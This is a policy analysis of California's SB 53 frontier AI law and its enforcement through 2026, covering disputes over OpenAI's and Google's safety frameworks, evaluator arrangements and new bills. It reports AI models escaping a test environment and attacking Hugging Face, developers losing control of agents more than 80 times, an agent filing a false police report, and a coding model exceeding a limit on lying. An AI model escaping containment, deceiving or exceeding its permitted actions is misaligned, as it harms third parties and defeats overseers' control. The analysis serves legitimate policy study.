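Anthropic's Risk Reports are the hardest change to classify. Williams and Freund noted that their contents broadly match both the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and the reports that developers prepare under the EU's Code. Anthropic may have designed one process to serve several purposes. But California's summaries are confidential, so SB 53 does not explain why Anthropic publishes its reports.

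SB 53 may also have had little influence because it required little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of laws and company frameworks up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had passed. A company that already meets such a law has little reason to rewrite its framework.

SB 53 has also had little time to change companies' frameworks. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so a company that published one just before the law took effect did not have to finish its first review until around the end of 2026.

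## Whether the state can hold a company to rules it wrote itself

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and California had not announced any penalties under it. The state had sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, over the safety of its models, but the front page of the complaint lists two older laws instead of SB 53. Several disputes from the law's first year help explain why a company's own promises are hard to enforce.

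### From a broken promise to a penalty

The Attorney General must first establish which document is the company's frontier AI framework, which version applied on the day in question, and what that version committed the company to do. The wording of that version limits the state's case, because SB 53 gives the state no other standard for judging the company's precautions.

Someone also has to notice the breach. Journalists and watchdog groups can compare a framework with the safety report for a new model, but they see only what the company publishes, which may not mention a skipped test or a safeguard that staff switched off during research. Employees are most likely to know, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Sometimes the company itself may not know.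 METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them, according to Derek Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

The state itself has one regular source of information. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the developers write these assessments themselves, SB 53 does not require anyone to check them against company records, and a different office has the power to sue.

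If the framework is unclear, the company interprets it first, usually while preparing a release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a disagreement before the model ships. The Attorney General may take a different view later, but a judge decides only if the state sues. It is hard to predict how a judge would read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But they tend to resolve doubts about penalties in the defendant's favour, which would help the company.

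To win a penalty against a company for violating its framework, the Attorney General must show that the company is a large frontier developer and did not do what it promised in the framework. He does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. A charge of making false statements about compliance is harder to prove, because SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company with an ambiguous framework can argue that it reasonably believed it was complying.

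SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law classifies a frontier developer as large. For Anthropic, whose revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in spring 2026, the maximum is about 0.005% of revenue, and the state would have to prove 40 violations to collect 0.2%. SB 1047 would have tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training, so the penalty would have grown as models became more expensive to train.

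SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a safeguard it promised, a court might find one violation, or one for each day the model remains available. Because the $1 million cap applies to each violation, the count could affect the total penalty more than the cap does.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

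If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to tighten security, guard against misuse by customers and help other organisations defend themselves. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model works against its developers by deceiving them, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The dispute arose from this last duty, which applies when OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally.

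The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own safety report. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

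Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI replied that critics had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report, the company had explained that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts agreed. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it was complying with SB 53.

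Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

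The Attorney General would need very different evidence in court depending on which reading applied. On the critics' reading, he could rely largely on the High rating and OpenAI's description of its safeguards, though he would also need to know how widely the company used the model internally. On OpenAI's reading, he would have to prove that the model could work independently for long periods, which OpenAI itself could not measure reliably.

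Calling the wording ambiguous also helped OpenAI because the company did not have to revise its framework if the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant. If the report added a condition, OpenAI arguably had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days. Calvin complained that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

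The critics probably had the better argument about the text, because OpenAI would not have needed to explain the autonomy condition in a separate report if the framework had stated it plainly. But this does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, since a court would still need to decide what the framework required and whether OpenAI's safeguards met it.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, California had announced no finding about the release.

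### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

A week after that release, the Midas Project found a different problem at Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode designed for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

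When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, and that people had used that model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

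This dispute falls under SB 53, which had taken effect six weeks earlier, but the evidence that Google broke a promise is weaker than in OpenAI's case. Google promised to evaluate the update, and it says it did. It is harder to tell whether the update also required a new transparency report. SB 53 gives developers considerable discretion over this, because each framework must explain how the company decides when a modified model needs one. To settle the question, the state would need to know which model Deep Think was running on, and only Google can say for certain.

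xAI's dispute predates the law. The company released the coding model that exceeded its limit on lying in August 2025, months before SB 53 took effect, so the state could not have penalised xAI for that release. Under SB 53, however, it would have been the easiest of the three to prosecute. The promise contained a number, the model's score was public, and the remaining question was whether the limit applied to coding models. Gallagher argued that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

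### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

Questions about OpenAI's compliance returned in July 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts thought the models might have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company did not say whether the models had reached it, but promised a technical report after a review. Johnston believed they had, but acknowledged that the framework's vague wording left room for dispute.

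In that article, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, although in February she had called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding in California. Her February description is correct for any document a company uses as its frontier AI framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

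On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

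Two of Bonta's allegations are that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled the public by repeatedly describing its monitoring and test environments as secure. The internal policies may not be the same as the published framework. OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations in court.

The complaint's front page cites California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which allows officials to act against dangers to the public. Neither requires the state to show that a company violated its framework. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the "unlawful" part of the unfair competition law can also cover violations of other statutes.

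These older laws let Bonta ask a court to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. A court would not decide that question under SB 53, while SB 1047 would have let the state raise it before any harm occurred. The new lawsuit followed a real attack, but it seeks to prevent further incidents. If Bonta wins, frontier developers will have to meet a standard of care that the legislature left out of SB 53.

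According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta says that even with formal powers to demand documents, he has not been able to learn about all the incidents OpenAI knows of. He would face the same difficulty in proving a hidden breach of a framework.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups have also turned to the unfair competition law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and lists incidents involving other companies' models, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.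 The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That goes much further than making companies follow their frameworks. Private plaintiffs must generally show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

### What the missing penalties mean

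There is also no public count of the incident reports and risk summaries that the Office of Emergency Services has received. The office does not have to publish its first yearly figures until 1 January 2027. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Wiener has called that a mistake, according to Pho. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), however, describes it as unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

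The absence of penalties is poor evidence that companies have followed their frameworks, because the Attorney General's office does not comment on investigations, the summaries of internal risk are confidential, and outsiders would be unable to see many breaches. It is also poor evidence that the state has neglected the law. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The office was investigating OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face attack.

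OpenAI's two cases make a more informative comparison. Bonta sued about four months after an attack with an identifiable victim, but had taken no public action ten months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An attack on another company is easier to explain to a judge than a disputed clause, and it justifies more of a small team's time. This suggests that California may rarely enforce a framework before something has gone wrong, even though SB 53 allows it to.

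Without a public case, companies also have no official guidance on how closely they must follow their frameworks. Their lawyers do not know whether a court would accept OpenAI's explanation, how it would count violations, or whether a minor delay in testing would matter. A single ruling, even with a small penalty, would give the whole industry some guidance.

### Disclosure and verification

Gallagher's main criticism of SB 53 and similar laws is that they "created accountability on paper, but no mechanism to check it". She adds that the laws set few minimum standards and that companies can weaken promises that become inconvenient. Audits would therefore not be enough. She argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it did, because the document was designed to be easy to follow.

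Gallagher's preferred model is financial auditing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a specialist nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies. She also cites a proposal by the researcher Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Under either arrangement, companies would have to follow rules written by someone else.

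In November 2026, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers defended SB 53 as a way for the state to learn enough to write better rules, with government bodies checking what companies disclose. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has made the related argument that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

Some of these people have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Ball now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, works at Anthropic. Another of the writers, Michael Chen, joined the Office of Emergency Services. All three did their work on the report before they moved. The moves don't make the argument wrong, but they show how few people have both the expertise to check frontier developers and no past or likely future job with one.

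Some events support the learning argument. Within 14 months of signing SB 53, Newsom was recommending stronger rules, and New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks. But little of the evidence behind the new recommendations seems to have come through SB 53. The public learned about the summer's incidents mostly from the companies' voluntary reports, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from Bonta's investigation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the confidential summaries taught state officials more.

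SB 53 therefore relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying that they comply. The Carnegie paper accepts part of this criticism and calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the state hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. Its case for SB 53 as a first step is reasonable, but it depends on the state adding the missing checks before companies' models become much more dangerous.

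Federal policy could interrupt that process. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, according to Gallagher.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, some companies began voluntarily allowing the kind of outside checks that SB 53 lacks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them.

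OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope for its work and can publish its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators like these could help with the hardest part of enforcing a framework. An outsider working inside OpenAI in February might have seen how widely staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, which safeguards were running, and whether the model could work independently for days. But the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. SB 53 requires either arrangement to continue only if the company has promised it in its frontier AI framework, which the company could change.

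The state was already considering whether to require such arrangements. In September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. He then asked experts to advise him by November on whether to place evaluators inside the leading developers and what should count as an adequate audit.

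Newsom also signed two laws on evaluators that month, according to Khari Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. The laws prepare for auditing by making it clearer who is qualified to do it, but they leave Newsom's experts to consider whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators.

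Standards for evaluators matter because many are hired by the companies whose systems they check, and they know a company can stop hiring them if they are too critical. General-purpose models are also hard to audit, since nobody can test every use. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower, signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

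On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Governor Newsom released the resulting recommendations. They call for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for proof that developers' methods of containing dangerous models work. They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

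### The December 2026 bills

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53 to put evaluators assigned by the state inside large developers. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest in the voluntary arrangements, because a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator or replace a critical one.

The bill would also change several other provisions of SB 53. The table uses Bauer-Kahan's summary and, for the computing threshold, Mowshowitz's reading of the bill in *RTFB* (2026).

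| Provision | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | State assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
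| Incidents like those of summer 2026 | Unclear whether reportable | Reportable |
| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue them |

AB 1 would restore and strengthen much of what legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025. The earlier version of SB 53 had annual audits and broader whistleblower protection, which AB 1 would also strengthen. Because AB 1 would determine which companies are covered by their research spending instead of their revenue, it would include a well-funded start-up that had built a powerful model but had few customers.

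State-assigned evaluators would make it much easier to discover that a company had broken its framework. They would not by themselves solve the other problem Gallagher raises, that a company can comply with a weak framework. Bauer-Kahan says the bill adds "substantive requirements", and her summary includes a duty to assess catastrophic risk but does not mention a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. If the final law sets no such level, evaluators may spend part of their time confirming that companies have followed undemanding rules.

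Mowshowitz supports AB 1 and expects something similar to pass once legislators fix some technical problems. He reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author and that Bonta's department is a formal co-sponsor, though Bauer-Kahan's page names only the Secure AI Project and Encode as co-sponsors. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bill, but not on behalf of their companies.

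State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would limit the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. It would also let the state limit how quickly capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

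Two other new bills have similar aims. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. None of the four had become law by 8 December, and each still had to pass both houses and reach the new governor.

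## Whether firms or legislators deserve credit for the resulting safeguards

California's legislators gave companies some of the credit in the text of SB 53. In finding (l), which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because reporting was uneven.

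### What the claimants gain

Legislators had good reason to be generous in crediting companies. A duty that companies already perform looks inexpensive and workable, and legislators could point to inconsistent reporting to explain why a law was still necessary. But the rest of SB 53 falls short of the finding. Each developer describes its own approach, so the reporting is hardly standardised, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in their transparency reports.

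Wiener made a similar claim in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while the bill was on Newsom's desk. He said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. He also said it enacted the recommendations of Newsom's working group and imposed no new liability for harm. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last AI bill, so it helped to present the new one as the work of companies and of experts Newsom had chosen. The release quoted Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, who thought Wiener and the working group deserved "great credit".

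In February 2026, Anthropic claimed some of the credit, writing that the principles behind the industry's voluntary standards, including its own policy, had "helped to inform the development of early AI policy". It named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The claim is modest, and the evidence supports it. But Anthropic made it in the announcement that dropped its pause commitment, where citing influence on legislation helped to show that the old policy had achieved something. Being known for inspiring these laws is also useful to a company that wants to influence future ones.

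All three accounts place voluntary practice before legislation, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it suited everyone. Wiener wanted his bill to seem moderate, and Anthropic wanted to be seen as having led the way. In these statements, neither mentioned METR or the governments that collected the companies' promises in Seoul.

### Inventing, spreading, preserving and enforcing

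A party can deserve credit for inventing a practice, spreading it, making it last or making it enforceable. Different people did most of the work on each of these.

METR and Anthropic have the best claim to inventing the company framework, since METR developed the idea and Anthropic turned it into rules for its own staff. Wiener's outline bill came out slightly earlier but drew on the same evaluators. Legislators invented some of the other duties in SB 53, such as the regular summaries of risk from internal use. The bill also requires companies to disclose incidents in which a model dangerously deceives its developer, which Wiener called a "world-first requirement."

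The British and South Korean governments probably did the most to spread frameworks. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but seven of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published their first framework only after promising one. CSIS thinks the wording of that promise probably came out of repeated negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. If so, the companies share the credit for spreading the practice, and some of the blame for the promise's loose definition of it.

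The idea also reached China independently of California. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. The framework has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and its creators meant it as a model for Chinese developers. All seven of the large developers compared earlier also had frameworks before Newsom signed the law, so the law has helped spread them mainly among other governments.

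Legislators have the strongest claim to credit for making frameworks last, though that claim is still largely untested. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer choose not to have a framework. But it can remove almost anything in it, and ARI points out that it can do so "simply by publishing an updated policy". The law therefore protects the existence of a framework much better than the safeguards it describes.

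The state deserves nearly all the credit for making frameworks enforceable, since no company had offered to pay a penalty for breaking its own. Wiener wrote SB 53, the legislature passed it and Newsom signed it. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it and worked with its author to get it passed. Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The third was the Secure AI Project.

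SB 53 sets no standard of care, so Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* overstates what the law achieved when it describes the result as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". That would have been a fair description of SB 1047.

The working group's contribution was more political than technical. Before it first met, companies already had frameworks and Wiener had written a bill requiring them. But legislators cited the group's work in two of SB 53's findings. The group's argument for disclosure also let Newsom sign a bill from the same senator without appearing to reverse himself. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no bill, so they deserve credit for making SB 53 acceptable but not for proposing it.

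### Dividing the credit

Listing contributions does not show how large each one was. The obvious way to measure a party's contribution is to compare what happened with what would have happened without that party.

Suppose that companies acting alone would produce 40 units of safeguards, legislators acting alone would produce 10, and both together produce 70. These numbers are invented, since safeguards have no standard unit. Without the companies, 60 of the 70 units would disappear, and without the legislators, 30 would. Those contributions add up to 90 rather than 70 because the sum counts twice the 20 units that require both parties, such as the deterrent effect of a penalty for breaking a detailed promise.

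Counterfactual credit can also be too low. Perhaps METR would have persuaded another company to publish a framework if Anthropic had refused, and perhaps Anthropic would have thought of something similar without METR. If both are true, removing either one changes little, and by this measure neither seems to deserve credit for an idea that plainly came from them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves the adding-up problem and gives interchangeable parties equal shares instead of nothing. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

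Two parties can join in only two orders. If the companies join first, they add 40 units and the legislators add the remaining 30. If the legislators join first, they add 10 and the companies add 60. Across the two orders, the companies add an average of 50 units and the legislators 20, for a total of 70.

These shares depend heavily on what companies would have done without legislators. Commercial pressure might have weakened their voluntary frameworks until they were worth only 10 units. Or companies might have produced half of the original 40 units only because they expected a law, and would have produced just 20 without that prospect. The table shows how the credit changes.

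| Invented scenario | Companies alone | Legislators alone | Both together | Companies' credit | Legislators' credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks would have survived without a law | 40 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Expected law produced half of the companies' 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Frameworks would have eroded without a law | 10 | 10 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The actual safeguards are the same in every row. With two parties, the difference between their shares of the credit always equals the difference between what each would have produced alone. Legislators would therefore deserve more than half the credit only if companies alone would have done less than legislators alone could have done.

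For California, the second row is the least likely, because expected state law was not the main reason for most of the frameworks. The choice between the other two rows is harder. xAI removed its capability thresholds before SB 53 passed, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the law took effect, so companies do weaken their commitments. Any estimate of how much they would have weakened them without a law is a guess. Something between the first and third rows seems most plausible, which would give the companies at least half the credit.

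The answer also depends on which parties are counted. METR makes no frontier models and passes no laws, so dividing credit between companies and legislators leaves it with none. Suppose METR counts as a third party, and every total in the first row would have been half as large without its ideas. Averaging over the six possible orders then gives companies about 38 units and legislators and METR about 16 each. Most of METR's share comes out of the companies' 50 units.

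Shapley values do not measure merit, because a company that publishes a framework reluctantly to meet a summit deadline gets the same value as one that publishes out of conviction, provided the safeguards are equally good.

### Requiring what companies already did

SB 53 required what the seven large developers were already doing, so it did not increase the number of frameworks among them. But it gave the state new information and powers, and it made publishing a framework a legal duty. Shortly before the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no company was legally required to publish its plans.

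The more serious mistake in this argument is to consider only one moment. If a company already locks its door every night, a rule requiring it to do so changes nothing at first. The rule's value depends on what happens when locking the door becomes inconvenient.

ARI makes a better case that SB 53 adds little. It argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it does not consider them important. That may go slightly too far, since the company would still have to describe some approach to all ten matters on the statute's list. But ARI's objection is that the law demands too little, which is different from saying that companies already did what it demands. A law that copied good existing practice could still be very useful later if it was demanding, and an undemanding law might be of little use even if no company had complied with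 it before.

### A floor for companies that want to retreat

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it predicted that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is the best argument for giving legislators more credit, and it came from a company with first-hand knowledge of those incentives.

Five months later, Anthropic weakened its own policy, and SB 53 did not prevent it. A legal minimum only helps when a company would otherwise do less than the law requires, and SB 53 required far less than Anthropic had promised before the change.

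This means the third row of the table gives legislators too much credit. That row assumes that frameworks would have eroded without the law and that the law prevents all of the erosion. If frameworks erode even with the law in place, so that companies and legislators together end up with 40 units instead of 70, each party would get 20. The legislators' share of the credit would rise from two-sevenths to a half, but they would contribute the same 20 units as in the first row, because their contribution grows only if the law prevents some of the erosion.

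There is some sign that the legal minimum is working. Anthropic's compliance document still covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks that its voluntary policy no longer covers. No company is known to have wanted to abandon its framework altogether and found that the law prevented it, though such a company would have little reason to announce it.

### Credit for a law that companies weakened

SB 53's findings present companies as pioneers of good practice, including some that lobbied against the bill or got parts of it removed. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote frameworks that the state could build on, but they also lobbied against the bill. Treating "the companies" as a single party obscures this difference by combining their frameworks with their lobbying. They can deserve credit for the frameworks and lose some for the lobbying.

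How much credit companies should lose for weakening the bill depends on what would have happened to a stronger one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that SB 53 with its audits and $10 million penalties would have produced 90 units, the weakened bill produced 70, and no bill would have left 40. If Newsom was sure to sign the weaker bill, companies would appear to have left the public 20 units worse off. But if he had only an even chance of signing the stronger bill, it was worth 65 units on average, which is less than the weaker bill's 70. The changes did harm only if the stronger bill had more than a 60% chance of being signed.

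There was a real risk of a second veto, but SB 53 was already much lighter than SB 1047 before legislators cut it back in September 2025. Anyone who lobbied to make a veto more likely also deserves little credit for a compromise that avoided one.

Anthropic's share of the credit is the hardest to judge, because it sought less enforcement before any harm occurred but offered to accept more liability afterwards, and it endorsed SB 53 when its large competitors did not. It therefore seems to deserve more credit for the law than the other developers, and some responsibility for the lack of any standard that a framework must meet.

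### Credit for a vetoed bill

SB 1047 never became law, but it contributed to what came later in at least three ways. The dispute over the bill forced companies to state in writing what they would accept. Newsom convened the working group because he had vetoed the bill. Legislators who wrote later bills could borrow from a tested text and had a good sense of which parts would draw the strongest opposition.

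Some of this influence made later laws weaker. According to the Carnegie Endowment, states moved towards transparency and away from liability partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS found that none of the newer bills it compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. If SB 1047's critics were right that its liability and shutdown provisions were premature, they can claim some credit too.

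A party that produces nothing alone can still have a positive Shapley value, as METR does in the example above. SB 1047 probably deserves some credit for SB 53, because California would likely not have had a similar law as early as 2025 if Wiener had never introduced the earlier bill. A modest transparency bill introduced in 2024 instead of SB 1047 might have passed a year before SB 53 did, with less opposition, but few companies had frameworks in early 2024, and the industry had less reason to accept disclosure requirements before it had faced a bill it disliked more.

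### New York and Illinois

SB 53 also influenced legislation in other states. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using "the same core regulatory template". The table compares the three laws, and its New York entries include the amendments made after the governor signed the law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
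|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits a year later |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes its measures "in detail" | Close to the other two, with an audit of compliance |
| Required outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

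New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before the final votes on SB 53, so California cannot take credit for New York having a law. But Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed replacing nearly all of the act's text with text based on SB 53, and the compromise used SB 53 as its starting point. New York's legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a dedicated oversight office, which large developers will pay for.

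The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and its maximum penalties fell by 90%. SB 53 gave the industry and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, a weaker law to point to. Without SB 53, the RAISE Act might have been stronger, or Hochul might have vetoed it, so it is unclear whether SB 53's effect on the act was positive.

Illinois is a better example of the template's value. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its law as modelled substantially on the other two, but Illinois added annual independent audits, which California had dropped. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will confirm that companies are following their own standards, but will not decide whether those standards are good enough. Such an audit only makes sense once a company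 has a framework it must follow, so Illinois built directly on the duty that California had created.

The Illinois law also helps show whether SB 53 had to lose its audit requirement. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. New York's legislators had dropped a similar requirement after what the NYU centre called "heavy industry influence". Either companies had changed their minds within a year or some of them had never objected very strongly. CSIS also reports that official concern rose sharply after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. An audit requirement that was politically possible in Illinois in the summer of 2026 may therefore not have been possible in California in September 2025.

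Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The states' laws reach further in practice, because a framework that a company publishes online for California is available to everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". For the same reason, the second and third laws add few new documents. They mostly add enforcers, since three attorneys general will be able to act when a company breaks a commitment, and from 2028 the Illinois auditors' findings may give them grounds to do so.

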